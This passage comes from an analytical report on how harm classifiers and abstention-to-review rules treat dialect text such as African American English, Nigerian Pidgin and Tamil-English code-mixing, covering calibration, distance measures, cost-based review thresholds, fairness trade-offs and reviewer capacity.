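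These are exam questions rather than judgments of harm, and the models are much weaker than the leading systems of 2026. The figure of 7.6 percent doesn't carry over to harm classifiers, because guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right but half of all "harmful or harmless" decisions. The limit on recalibration follows from the arithmetic, so it applies to any classifier recalibrated with a rising curve.

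### A contrary result on Indian English

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, expected confidence to be less reliable on dialect and found the reverse. They tested Jev, a commercial decision model, on 266 items that asked which feature of Indian English a text contained. Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.063, compared with a median of 0.157 on seven other tasks with short texts. The next lowest ECE among the 22 models on the dialect task was 0.181. When Jev had at least 90 percent confidence, it was right 92.2 percent of the time.

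This shows that unfamiliar English does not always ruin calibration. But it is a single test of one dialect, and labeling a grammatical feature is different from deciding whether a post is a threat. The same model did much worse at predicting toxicity in conversations, where only 61.1 percent of its answers with at least 90 percent confidence were right. On an empathy task, it had that much confidence in 78 percent of its answers, but only 38.3 percent of those were right. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend checking confidence against a small labeled sample for each kind of judgment before relying on it.

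None of these studies measured how reliably a harm classifier's confidence is lower when it misjudges text in AAE, Nigerian Pidgin or Singlish. An operator who can't assume that confidence is reliable in these cases needs to consider signals that don't depend on the classifier's score.

### Distance from the training data

A system can measure how far a text lies from the texts on which the classifier was trained. The classifier turns every text into a list of numbers, and texts that it treats alike get similar lists. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which compares a text's numbers with the average for the training texts and takes the usual spread into account. If the numbers vary independently, the squared distance is

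$$d^2 = \sum_{i} \left(\frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

where x_i is the text's i-th number, and μ_i and σ_i are the mean and standard deviation of that number in the training data. A difference of 5 adds only 0.25 if the standard deviation is 10, but adds 25 if it is 1. The full version also corrects for numbers that tend to rise and fall together. The system sends a text to review if the distance exceeds a threshold.

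*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) found that Mahalanobis distance worked far better than ordinary straight-line distance at spotting requests that a dialogue assistant was not built to handle. It could still fail when the assistant supported only one of two related actions, because the unsupported request looked much like a supported one. A classifier might similarly fail to flag AAE as unfamiliar, because AAE shares most of its words with standard English.

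Das, Vadi and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance outperformed other methods at detecting dialects missing from a model's training data (*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Dialect Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, 2023). But they worked with recorded speech, which carries an accent that writing mostly loses.

A language model can provide a similar signal by estimating how probable a text is, since unfamiliar wording gets a low probability. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* compares this approach with using the classifier's confidence, on 14 pairs of English datasets. Text probability was consistently better than confidence at detecting a change of style or genre, but worse at detecting a change in the features relevant to the label. This suggests that text probability would work better on the dream sentence than on "die die must try". Both methods generally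 failed on test cases written to be difficult for models.

The main weakness of any distance measure is that a classifier can judge unfamiliar text correctly and misjudge familiar text. In Kim and colleagues' image-filter study, a distance threshold would probably have sent more Jamaican English prompts than AAE prompts to review, even though one filter wrongly flagged far more of the AAE prompts.

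Measuring distance from the training data is even less useful when a classifier has learned to associate a dialect with harm. If a classifier were trained on many AAE tweets, nearly all of them labeled toxic, a harmless AAE tweet would be close to the training data and still get a high toxicity score.

### Disagreement between models or versions

Another option is to judge a text several times and treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. The judgments can come from different models, repeated runs of one model, or one model given different instructions, as in Wawer and Chudziak's rule for choosing posts for human review.

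Using several models can expose a misunderstood dialect if the models make different mistakes. For example, the two BERT classifiers trained on different tweets mostly gave opposite labels to harmless uses of the n-word spelling that ends in "-a", so comparing them would have revealed the problem. But models often share mistakes. In Wang and Song's experiment, all four models were wrong on 26 of the 3,728 test cases, about 9.5 times as many as independent errors would produce. Most of these cases were insults or threats against individuals, which the models labeled as hate speech and the benchmark did not. Models that had all learned to link AAE with offensiveness could likewise flag the same harmless text.

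Repeated runs are easier to arrange because they need only one model. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that chat models' responses to harmful requests varied more in languages with little training data, so variation gives some information about unfamiliar language. But it was little help in choosing which answers to trust in Grimbly's study, where three models each answered every African-language question ten times. When the answers were ranked by agreement, none could be accepted at the English error rate, and taking 40 samples instead of ten did not change that.

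A system can also rewrite a post in standard English, score both versions, and send the post to review if the scores differ a lot. This test would flag Kim and colleagues' request for a photograph of an unmade bed, which scored far higher in AAE. It can catch a learned link between dialect and harm even when the classifier is confident. But it depends on an accurate rewrite, and a model that misunderstands the dialect could remove a threat or add one.

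Wang and Song used the same idea with identity groups. Changing only the group in a hateful sentence changed Hy4's verdict for at least one group in 10.5 percent of the sentence patterns, compared with 0.9 percent for MiniMax. MiniMax was the most consistent of the four models, but its confidence was a worse guide to its errors than GLM's or DeepSeek's. Consistency and confidence evidently measure different things, so an operator may get more from using both.

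### Dialect identifiers

A dialect identifier is a separate model that estimates which variety a text is in. Zhou and colleagues explain that one example, the Blodgett model, was trained on 60 million tweets and gives each tweet a probability for each of four categories: AAE, white-aligned English, Hispanic and other. A platform could send a flagged post to a reviewer whenever the AAE probability exceeded, say, 80 percent. Since this rule ignores the classifier's confidence, it would send even wrongful flags made with 99 percent confidence to a reviewer, provided the identifier recognized the dialect.

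The objection is that such a label can stand in for race. Garg and colleagues warn of this in their survey, and add that people could use fake accounts to imitate a group's dialect and discredit that group. A platform that treats posts differently because they are in AAE will mostly treat Black users' posts differently, even if it never records anyone's race. *Towards a Deep Multi-layered Dialectal Language Analysis* (2022) also cautions that better tools for non-standard varieties can enable automated discrimination.

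The label also doesn't reliably indicate a speaker's race. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), which introduced the Blodgett model, notes that not all African Americans speak AAE and not all AAE speakers are African American. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) makes the same point and adds that AAE varies by region, gender and migration history. An identifier may recognize some of these forms and miss others.

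Garg and colleagues suspect that the Blodgett model may have absorbed stereotypes from Twitter, and they prefer dialect labels from people. They cite a dataset that took users' race from their Twitter profiles. In it, "bitch" and the n-word spelled with a final "-a" were more strongly associated with white users, the opposite of what Davidson and colleagues had found with the Blodgett labels.

The seriousness of the objection depends partly on what the platform does with the label. In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, 15 of the 50 harmless AAE posts scored 0.5 or more. Reviewing every AAE post would delay all 50, whereas reviewing only the flagged ones would delay just the 15 that the system would otherwise have flagged wrongly, so the label would help the writers. The platform would still be sorting posts by a proxy for race, and it could later use the same label for something less benign.

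Passing the dialect label on to the next reviewer also carries a risk, because a label that helps a human could make a model's judgments worse. Sap and colleagues found that crowd workers called fewer AAE tweets offensive once they knew the dialect. In Kondapally and colleagues' experiments, however, naming the dialect in the prompt increased the bias in the traits that language models assigned to tweets.

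An operator can use dialect labels without attaching one to each new post. *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness* (2024) uses them during training to teach a model to recognize AAE alongside social bias. This approach still depends on the Blodgett data, and the paper describes its methods as not ready for production use.

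## Does abstention protect dialect speakers from wrongful flags?

Abstention protects the writer of a harmless dialect post only if the classifier's score falls inside the review band and the post then gets better treatment than it would if flagged. Abstention can also raise average accuracy a lot while accuracy for the group with the most errors improves little or even falls.

### Which posts to review

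The review band of 0.5 to 0.9 in the earlier examples was arbitrary. C. K. Chow showed how to choose a better one in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which describes the best rule for letting a recognition system decline to decide. The rule compares what each action would cost on average. Let p be the probability that a post is harmful. In a version that lets misses and false flags have different costs, the expected costs are

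$$\text{allow} = p\,C_{\text{miss}} \qquad \text{flag} = (1-p)\,C_{\text{flag}} \qquad \text{review} = C_{\text{review}}$$

because allowing a post is a mistake only if it is harmful, and flagging it is a mistake only if it is harmless. The system takes the cheapest action, so it sends a post to review when

$$\frac{C_{\text{review}}}{C_{\text{miss}}} < p < 1 - \frac{C_{\text{review}}}{C_{\text{flag}}}$$

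Suppose a miss carries a loss of 10, a false flag 5 and a review 1, and let p be the probability that a post is harmful. To minimize expected loss, the system allows posts with p below 0.1, flags those with p above 0.8 and reviews the rest. At p = 0.5, the expected loss is 5 for allowing, 2.5 for flagging and 1 for reviewing. If a review carried a loss of more than about 3.3, the system should review nothing and flag every post with p above one third, the point at which allowing and flagging have the same expected loss.

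The losses depend on the kind of harm. If the posts might be death threats and a miss has a loss of 100, the review band starts at 0.01. The loss for a review is fixed only if the reviewer is always right. A reviewer who misreads the dialect adds some of the loss from a false flag.

Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023), in *How do you feel?*, tried to measure these costs for hate speech. They asked 68 social media users to rate how strongly they agreed or disagreed with a fictional platform's decisions, on a scale with no upper limit. The values were -28.08 for a miss, -16.69 for a false flag and -4.82 for a review. If right decisions count as zero, posts with p between 0.17 and 0.71 would go to review under Chow's rule. But the participants rated the decisions as readers, and someone whose own post the platform had pushed down the feed might object more strongly to a false flag.

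Lammerts and colleagues then used the ratings to find the best confidence threshold for three hate speech classifiers. When correct decisions were given a value of zero, the best thresholds sent 20 to 32 percent of tweets from the same dataset as the training data to review. For tweets from another dataset, they sent at least 98 percent, because the classifiers made so many confident mistakes that they were hardly worth using. The other dataset did not consist of dialect, but an operator could face the same problem with an unfamiliar variety.

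When the calculation also included the participants' positive ratings of right decisions, the classifiers did best by sending almost nothing to review. That result is less persuasive because the calculation assigns no value to a review that reaches the right verdict.

### When the score is wrong

Chow's rule requires the true probability of harm, but the operator has only the classifier's score. Suppose a post in AAE is harmless, but 1 in 20 posts like it are harmful, so its true p is 0.05. With penalties of 10, 5 and 1, the system should allow it. The table shows what happens at three scores.

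| Score | Action | Expected cost if the score were right | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Allow | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | Review | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | Flag | 0.50 | 4.75 |

A score of 0.5 is a bad estimate, but it does little damage, because the platform pays for a review and the writer may have to wait. At 0.9, the system flags the post without review, which does more than nine times as much damage as allowing it. A classifier that has learned to link the dialect with harm may well make this kind of error.

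Small errors in the score often don't matter, because only errors that carry a post across a cut-off change the decision. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the upper cut-off is 0.8, a post gets the same treatment at 0.88 as at 0.96. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes several thresholds tied to the classes in the data. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), exact probabilities are impossible to obtain in practice, so every real system has this problem to some degree.

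### Average accuracy and group accuracy

A risk-coverage curve shows how many errors abstention removes. To draw one, an evaluator ranks a classifier's verdicts by confidence, keeps only the most confident share (the coverage) and calculates the error rate among them (the risk), then repeats this for other shares. The earlier example of 1,000 posts has a similar trade-off. The error rate is 10 percent if the system decides every post at a threshold of 0.5, and about 2.2 percent if it decides 87.9 percent of them and leaves the review band to someone else.

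In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) measured accuracy separately for different groups in five datasets of images and text. As the classifiers abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy for the worst-served group often did not rise as much. In one dataset, MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the classifier abstained on half of the cases, accuracy rose from 77 to 95 percent for the second-worst group but only from 65 to 75 percent for the worst, widening the gap between them from 12 to 20 percentage points.

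The worst group in MultiNLI tends to be neutral sentence pairs that contain a word such as "never", because classifiers learn to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. If a classifier has learned to treat a feature of AAE as a sign of toxicity, the effect could be similar. When a classifier identified hair color in a dataset of celebrity photographs, its accuracy for the worst group fell as it abstained more.

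Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin of each verdict, which is the classifier's confidence, counted as positive if the verdict is right and negative if it is wrong. On their scale, a verdict with a probability of 0.5 has a confidence of 0, and a verdict with a probability of about 0.88 has a confidence of 1. A system that abstains whenever confidence is below 1 therefore drops every verdict with a margin between -1 and 1. The table shows the effect on three invented groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

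| Center of the group's margins | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy with abstention | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| -0.5 | 31% | 18% | 38% |

For the group centered at 1, the wrong verdicts are in the thin tail of the curve, so cutting out the middle removes most of them and leaves many of the right ones. Abstention instead removes most of the right verdicts for the group centered at -0.5, because those are in its thin tail. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric curves, including bell curves, abstention raises accuracy when accuracy starts above 50 percent and lowers it when accuracy starts below.

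Accuracy on harmless dialect posts can be close to that line. One of Sap and colleagues' networks correctly classified only 54 percent of non-offensive AAE tweets. Real margin distributions are less regular than bell curves, and on three of the five datasets the worst group's accuracy went both up and down as the classifier abstained more.

Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that made the same numbers of right and wrong decisions overall but spread its abstentions evenly across groups. The real classifiers were substantially less accurate than the hypothetical ones on the worst group. Abstention mostly helped groups on which the classifiers were already accurate.

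One of the five datasets, Civil Comments, contains comments on news articles, labeled for toxicity. The classifier did worst on toxic comments that mention Christianity, so its errors in that group were failures to flag. The study is good evidence that abstention can widen gaps between groups, but it doesn't measure wrongful flags on dialect.

### Identity mentions in Civil Comments

Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, studied the same collection in more detail, using a classifier built on the small language model DistilBERT. Surana groups comments by the identity they mention, such as white or Muslim people, regardless of the writer's dialect. Some groups are small; of the 20,000 test comments, 276 mention white people, 247 Muslims, 146 Black people and 83 Jews.

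The table shows the overall error rate as the classifier defers more of its least confident verdicts. The other columns show how many percentage points higher the error rate is for comments that mention a group than for comments that mention no identity. Errors include misses and false flags.

| Coverage | Overall error rate | White people | Muslims | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | +19.9 | +9.3 | +3.6 |
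| 90% | 2.41% | +13.1 | +2.2 | +2.0 |
| 80% | 1.26% | +13.5 | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| 70% | 0.75% | +11.4 | +3.7 | +0.1 |

Deferring 30 percent of the comments removed most of the errors and nearly closed the gap for comments about women. But the gap for comments that mention white people was still about 11 points. Surana attributes this to harmless comments that the classifier confidently labels toxic. Abstention would also fail to protect dialect speakers from confident errors like these.

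Surana's other figures suggest a different explanation. Only 0.5 percent of the harmless comments about white people, about one comment, scored above 0.9. At 70 percent coverage, the confidence cut-off was probably around 0.95, because the classifier was well calibrated overall and was wrong on roughly 5 percent of the last tenth of comments to be deferred. Hardly any false flags could have passed that cut-off, so the remaining errors were probably mostly harmful comments that the classifier missed. If so, abstention did protect harmless comments from this classifier, and the remaining gap was in those misses.

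However, training methods meant to make the classifier fairer can push harmless comments above the review band. Surana tried reweighting, which gives comments from rare groups more influence during training, and group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), which keeps shifting influence towards whichever group the classifier is handling worst. The share of harmless comments about white people that scored above 0.9 rose from 0.5 percent to 10.4 percent with reweighting and 9.3 percent with group DRO. A comment condemning "the Nazi scum in Charlottesville", which the dataset labels harmless, went from 0.88 to 0.99 with both methods. A review band that ends at 0.9 would have caught it before the fairness training but not afterwards.

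Reweighting improved the scores of most harmless comments about white people, lowering their average from 0.214 to 0.129, but it made a minority of scores much worse. It also roughly tripled the calibration gap between these comments and those that mention no identity. Group DRO removed the calibration gaps by making calibration poor everywhere, raising the overall expected calibration error from 0.013 to 0.134. Abstention then became counterproductive, because the error rate rose as the classifier deferred more.

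In Jones and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, group DRO brought the groups' accuracy closer together, and abstention then helped the worst group about as much as the others. Surana's version still gave 83 percent of the weight to comments without identity mentions, so it may not be a fair test of the method. But because the results conflict, an operator who retrains a classifier to treat dialects more fairly can't assume that the old review band still works.

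### Fairness constraints on abstention

An operator can also make fairness part of the abstention rule. In *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) let the operator choose what share of each group's cases the classifier decides, for example 90 percent for everyone, or less for a group that needs more human attention. Their method finds the most accurate rule that flags the same share of decided cases in every group. This rule sends cases to review when their scores fall within a band whose center and width differ between groups. The method works with an existing classifier and needs only unlabeled examples from each group. On a credit dataset of 1,000 people, with sex as the group, abstaining on 1 percent of cases made the decisions much fairer without reducing accuracy.

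However, equal flag rates are a poor goal for harm classifiers. Suppose 5 percent of AAE posts and 10 percent of other posts are harmful, and the system must flag 10 percent of each. Even a classifier that ranked every post perfectly would flag 5 harmless posts in every 100 AAE posts, and no harmless posts from the other group. Schreuder and Chzhen also assume that whoever handles the deferred cases is accurate and fair, and they warn operators not to overlook this assumption.

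*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), which was tested on exam questions, caps each group's error rate instead. The drawback is that a group with a high error rate always gets fewer automatic decisions. Grimbly found an extreme case, in which models held to their English error rate could answer only 7.6 percent of the questions in African languages.

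A single threshold can also give groups very different coverage. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) shows that, for image classifiers, coverage is equal across groups at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group membership. Changing how the classifier calculates confidence can make abstention more even, but a score that helped on one dataset might help less on another.

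Frequent review can itself be a disadvantage. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines this under UK law, using hypothetical systems that predict loan defaults and reoffending. Predictions would be more uncertain for people from groups with little training data, so the system would send their cases more often to a slower and less consistent manual process. The paper argues that this could be unlawful indirect discrimination unless the operator can justify it, which includes showing that less discriminatory alternatives would not be adequate. The alternatives it gives include recalibration, separate thresholds for each group, and giving the human decision-maker the prediction with a warning that it is uncertain.

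The argument applies only partly to dialect. A loan applicant sent to manual review loses a quick decision that might have been favorable. Delaying a harmless AAE post is an improvement if the system would otherwise have wrongly flagged it, but a real disadvantage if the system would have allowed it.

### Separate thresholds for dialects

A simpler remedy is to require a higher score before flagging a post in African American English (AAE). The main objection comes from research on other kinds of decisions. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) shows that meeting common fairness standards requires different thresholds for different races, which conflicts with treating individuals equally regardless of race. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) adds that false positive rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group. If one group has more posts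 of middling risk, it will have a higher false positive rate even when the scores are accurate and the threshold is the same for everyone.

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives a medical example. Suppose the best policy is to screen everyone whose diabetes risk is above 1.5 percent, which is about 85 percent of people overall. Screening exactly 85 percent of each racial group would mean screening some people below that risk and turning away others above it, so some members of every group would be worse off.

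These objections are strong when a score corresponds to the same risk for every group, but much of the evidence on AAE suggests that it doesn't. If only half of the AAE posts that score 0.9 or more are harmful, their true p is 0.5, and Chow's rule with costs of 10, 5 and 1 would send all of them to review. Other posts with the same score might be harmful 90 percent of the time, and the system should flag those. Score thresholds would then differ between the two groups so that the threshold on actual risk stays the same. This can protect harmless dialect posts from confident errors, but the operator needs labeled dialect posts to find out what risk each score corresponds to, and reviewers have more work.

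Surana tried setting a separate threshold for each identity group, with little effect. This reduced the error gap for comments about white people by only 0.2 percentage points and increased it for comments about Muslims by 1.9. Surana chose the thresholds to equalize total errors, so the result doesn't show how well thresholds chosen to equalize only false flags would work. It does suggest that moving a threshold achieves little when harmless and harmful comments have similar scores.

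The system also has to identify the dialect, and the groups depend on the probability cut-off the operator chooses. Halevy and colleagues counted a tweet as AAE if the Blodgett model gave it a probability of at least 0.6, because the usual 0.8 would have left them with too few tweets. On a platform, a writer whose posts usually get 0.7 would have the AAE threshold if the cut-off were 0.6 and the ordinary threshold if it were 0.8. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticizes existing abstention methods for checking fairness only for coarse groups, which leaves gaps between smaller subgroups. One threshold for all AAE could likewise suit some regional varieties much better than others.

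### Showing or holding the post

Suppose no reviewer is available for the earlier review band of 81 harmless and 40 harmful posts. With a penalty of 10 for each miss and 5 for each false flag, showing all the posts totals 400 and holding them all totals 405. The totals are almost the same, but holding the posts harms the 81 people who wrote something harmless, while showing them harms the people whom the 40 harmful posts insult or threaten.

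When the platform holds posts, it silences dialect speakers disproportionately. Suppose that 13 of the 81 harmless posts in the band are in AAE, out of 50 harmless AAE posts overall. Holding the band then silences 26 percent of harmless AAE posts but only 8 percent of the others (68 of 850). If the platform shows the posts in the band instead, it wrongly flags only harmless posts that score above 0.9, say 2 in AAE and 7 in other English. The false positive rate is then 4 percent for AAE and 0.8 percent for the others. AAE writers are still about five times as likely to get a wrongful flag, but far fewer of them are affected than when the platform holds the band.

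Showing the posts can harm dialect speakers too, because they are also readers and targets. A threat in Nigerian Pidgin is probably aimed at someone who reads Pidgin. For serious threats, the balance shifts strongly toward holding posts. If a miss is given a loss of 100 instead of 10, the total loss from showing the band is 4,000, while the loss from holding it is still 405.

The best default can also differ by dialect. Suppose only 1 of the 40 harmful posts is in AAE. For the 14 AAE posts in the band, showing them gives a loss of 10 and holding them gives a loss of 65. For the remaining posts, showing them gives a loss of 390 and holding them gives a loss of 340. Showing the AAE posts and holding the rest therefore gives the lowest total loss, 350. This policy has the same drawbacks as separate thresholds, and people who learn about it could write abuse in imitation AAE to keep it visible.

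The default may also affect how people feel about review. In Lammerts and colleagues' survey, the fictional platform left doubtful posts visible for up to 24 hours while they waited for a moderator, so participants' mild dislike of review reflects the risk of seeing a hateful post in the meantime. They might have rated review differently if the platform had hidden harmless posts for a day.

For a chatbot, showing means answering the request and holding means refusing it. A wrongful refusal harms only the user, whereas a harmful answer may hurt someone outside the conversation. An operator who refuses by default is therefore asking dialect speakers to accept wrongful refusals for other people's safety. That may be reasonable for a question about explosives, but it is hard to defend for one about bad dreams.

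## What happens when dialect text is escalated to a human reviewer?

Escalating a harmless dialect post helps its writer only if a reviewer gets to it in time and understands it. The reviewer may get to it late because unfamiliar text can more than double the number of posts that need review, and may misunderstand it because platforms often assign those posts to people who speak a different variety of the language.

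### The same posts in English, mixed language and Tamil

In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) ran the same content through a moderation system in English, in a mix of Tamil and English, and in Tamil. The mixed version provides direct evidence on code-mixing but only indirect evidence on dialects of English.

The English texts came from HateBenchSet, a labeled collection for testing hate speech detectors on text written by language models. A program produced the other two versions. The researchers inspected 500 of the pairs by hand. Filtering removed about a quarter of the candidates and left 3,017 test posts, each in all three versions and with the label of its English original.

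Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues trained the classifier, a multilingual BERT model, to detect hate using only the English versions. The system allowed posts that scored below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80 and sent the rest to review. The researchers chose these thresholds on 738 other English texts to minimize the review rate while allowing at most 5 percent of hateful posts and flagging at most 10 percent of harmless ones. They used the same thresholds for all three versions.

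| Version | Hateful posts allowed | Harmless posts flagged | All posts sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.0% | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| Tamil-English mix | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| Tamil | 0.9% | 6.0% | 63.7% |

Switching from English to the mixed version changed the system's action on 26.5 percent of posts, and switching to Tamil changed it on 55.7 percent. Fewer hateful posts got through in both cases, so the burden of the unfamiliar language fell on reviewers and on people whose posts were harmless.

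We can work out what happened to the harmless posts alone because the paper also reports how often each action turned into another. In English, the system allowed about 77 percent of them at once and sent 16 percent to review. In the mixed version, it allowed about half at once and sent 40 percent to review.

The system had sent roughly four fifths of the newly flagged harmless posts to review when they were in English. In one of the paper's examples, it sent "I don't think there is anything bad about being a Muslim" to review but flagged the mixed-language version, "Muslim aga iruppathil entha problem-um illa". A reviewer would presumably have cleared the English post, but the system would have flagged the mixed-language version before any reviewer saw it.

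The opposite happened with Tamil posts. The classifier was unsure about most of them, so they went to review, and it wrongly flagged about as few as it did in English. This is probably because the mixed posts still contained English words such as "Muslim" and "problem", which the classifier could score confidently without using the grammar that made the sentence harmless. AAE and Nigerian Pidgin also share much of their vocabulary with standard English, so they may behave more like the mixed posts than like Tamil.

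The rates depend heavily on the classifier. A second classifier, MetaHateBERT, wrongly flagged 2.9 percent of harmless posts in English and 43.6 percent in the mixed version, while its review rate fell from 46.3 to 44.3 percent. An operator who watched only the size of the review queue would have missed the increase in wrongly flagged posts. A third classifier, HateBERT, sent every post to review in both versions.

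Real mixed posts might not give the same figures. One harmless example, "Pacific Islanders oru racial group indigenous", looks more like scrambled English with one Tamil word ("oru", meaning "a") than something a Tamil speaker would write. The filtering may also have removed the messiest posts, which could be the hardest to classify.

### Reviewing posts when two versions disagree

Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues tested two other ways to choose posts for review. The first sends a post to review when the classifier's confidence is below 96.5 percent. For a classifier with two labels, this is a wider review band, from 0.035 to 0.965. The second compares the English version of a post with the mixed (or Tamil) version. If the system would take the same action on both, it takes that action. Otherwise, it sends the post to review.

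| Version | Rule | Hateful posts allowed | Harmless posts flagged | All posts sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Confidence | 4.1% | 3.1% | 19.7% |
| Tamil-English mix | Confidence | 1.6% | 3.2% | 41.7% |
| Tamil-English mix | Disagreement | 0.3% | 4.6% | 35.5% |
| Tamil | Confidence | 1.2% | 0.7% | 78.6% |
| Tamil | Disagreement | 0.5% | 1.4% | 67.5% |

On mixed posts, the disagreement rule allowed less hate than the confidence rule and needed fewer reviews, but it wrongly flagged more harmless posts. With the earlier penalties of 10 for a miss, 5 for a false flag and 1 for a review, and assuming that reviewers are always right, the total for 1,000 mixed posts is about 620 with the original thresholds, 580 with the confidence rule and 490 with the disagreement rule. (About half of the test posts were hateful, so the totals would be quite different on a real platform.)

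However, the disagreement rule needs a second version of each post, which a platform would not have. The study started from the English version, but someone who writes in a mixture of Tamil and English supplies only the mixture. The platform would have to produce the English version itself, and the study did not measure the cost or errors of doing so. If an accurate English version existed, the platform could score that instead. Applying the confidence rule to the English versions gives a total of about 480, slightly better than the disagreement rule, with far fewer reviews.

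### The review queue

All of these rules move work to reviewers, who are in short supply. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer per month. They built a mathematical model of a platform in this position.

In the model, a classifier identifies only a post's type, such as one containing a particular sensitive word. It then keeps or removes the post for now, and either adds it to the review queue or doesn't. A reviewer who reaches the post finds out how harmful it is. Meanwhile, a harmful post left up keeps doing damage for as long as people view it, and a harmless post that was taken down keeps losing readers.

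Lykouris and Weng find two faults with fixed thresholds. The first is that an average harm score doesn't measure how much a review would help. Suppose every post of one type would do 1 unit of harm if left up. Removing them all is right, so reviewing them wouldn't improve the decision. Among posts of another type, half would do 10 units of harm if left up, and removing the other half would do 8 units of damage. Leaving these posts up also does a net average of 1 unit of harm per post, but removing them all does an average of 4 units of damage per post, which a review would avoid. Dialect posts could easily be of the second type if the classifier detects the same swear word in each of them and can't distinguish friendly uses from hostile ones.

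The second fault is that fixed thresholds take no account of the queue. When many borderline posts arrive at once, the thresholds keep adding to the backlog, and when few arrive, reviewers sit idle while the system makes mistakes that they could have caught. Lykouris and Weng's rule sends a post to review if

$$\beta \, r \, \ell > Q$$

where r is the average loss per period from the best automatic decision for posts of that type, ℓ is the number of periods in which people will view the post, Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, and β is a weight. In the example above, r is 4. If people view each post for 10 periods and β is 1, a new post joins the queue only if fewer than 40 similar posts are ahead of it.

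Lykouris and Weng prove that relying only on the classifier, or only on reviewers, can produce an average excess loss that grows in proportion to the longest time that posts stay in view. Under their rule, this loss grows only with the square root of that time, and they show that no fixed procedure can do better.

The model also shows how a dialect error can last. A classifier learns from reviewers' verdicts, but only on the posts it sends them. If it flags harmless AAE posts with high confidence, nobody reviews them and nothing corrects it. Lykouris and Weng's remedy is to keep one place in the queue for a post of a type the system still has little data on, even when reviewing it would bring little benefit for that post itself. An operator could use that place for dialect posts. But in the model, every reviewer sees the true harm in every post and all reviewers form a single pool, so it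 can't represent a reviewer who can't read Pidgin.

### Hate speech on Nigerian Twitter

In *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) estimated how much human review a real community would need. They collected 2.2 billion tweets from users whose profiles gave a location in Nigeria. About 77 percent of the tweets were in English and 7 percent in Nigerian Pidgin, with smaller shares in Hausa, Yoruba and a mixture of English and Pidgin. Four Nigerian annotators, one from each of the country's four largest ethnic groups, labeled a random sample of 30,000 tweets.

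Only 0.16 percent of the tweets in the sample were hateful, and all the classifiers detected them poorly. The best ones, trained on Nigerian tweets, had an average precision of about 34 percent, where 100 would mean that every hateful tweet scored higher than every other tweet. Perspective API's average precision was 4.3 percent. A classifier trained on US posts gave very high hate scores to tweets containing a Hausa phrase for "how are you", because one of the words is spelled like an antisemitic slur. No threshold gave acceptable results, so Tonneau and colleagues considered having people review the highest-scoring tweets.

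| Share of tweets reviewed | Tweets reviewed per day | Share of hateful tweets caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,200 | 60% |
| 10% | 92,000 | 76% |

At the sample's rate, Nigerian Twitter would have about 1,500 hateful tweets a day. Reviewing 1 percent of all tweets would catch about 900 of them (60 percent), or one for every ten reviews. Reviewing 10 percent would catch about 240 more (76 percent in total), but it would take nearly 83,000 more reviews a day, or about 350 for each additional hateful tweet. The true figures could be well above or below these, because the sample contained only 49 hateful tweets and the difference between 60 and 76 percent is about eight of them.

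Nigeria may be a favorable case, because the classifier was made for it. *HateDay* (2024), which tested publicly available classifiers on one day of tweets, estimates that reviewing 1 percent of tweets would catch only 20 to 40 percent of hate in most of the languages and countries it covers. Catching more than 80 percent would require reviewing at least 10 percent of tweets.

A platform can't work out how many reviewers it needs from its classifier's accuracy. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from medicine, where AI systems audited patient records and clinicians checked the doubtful cases. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate on their own, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent, but reaching 76 percent required clinicians to check 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's. A platform would likewise have to measure its review load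 directly, and do so separately for dialect posts if their load differs as much as it did for the Tamil-English mix.

### Whether the reviewer can read the dialect

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer who opens a post will judge it correctly. The best-documented doubts about this assumption involve Arabic, whose dialects can differ enough to confuse speakers from different countries. The word "qar'a", for example, means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia.

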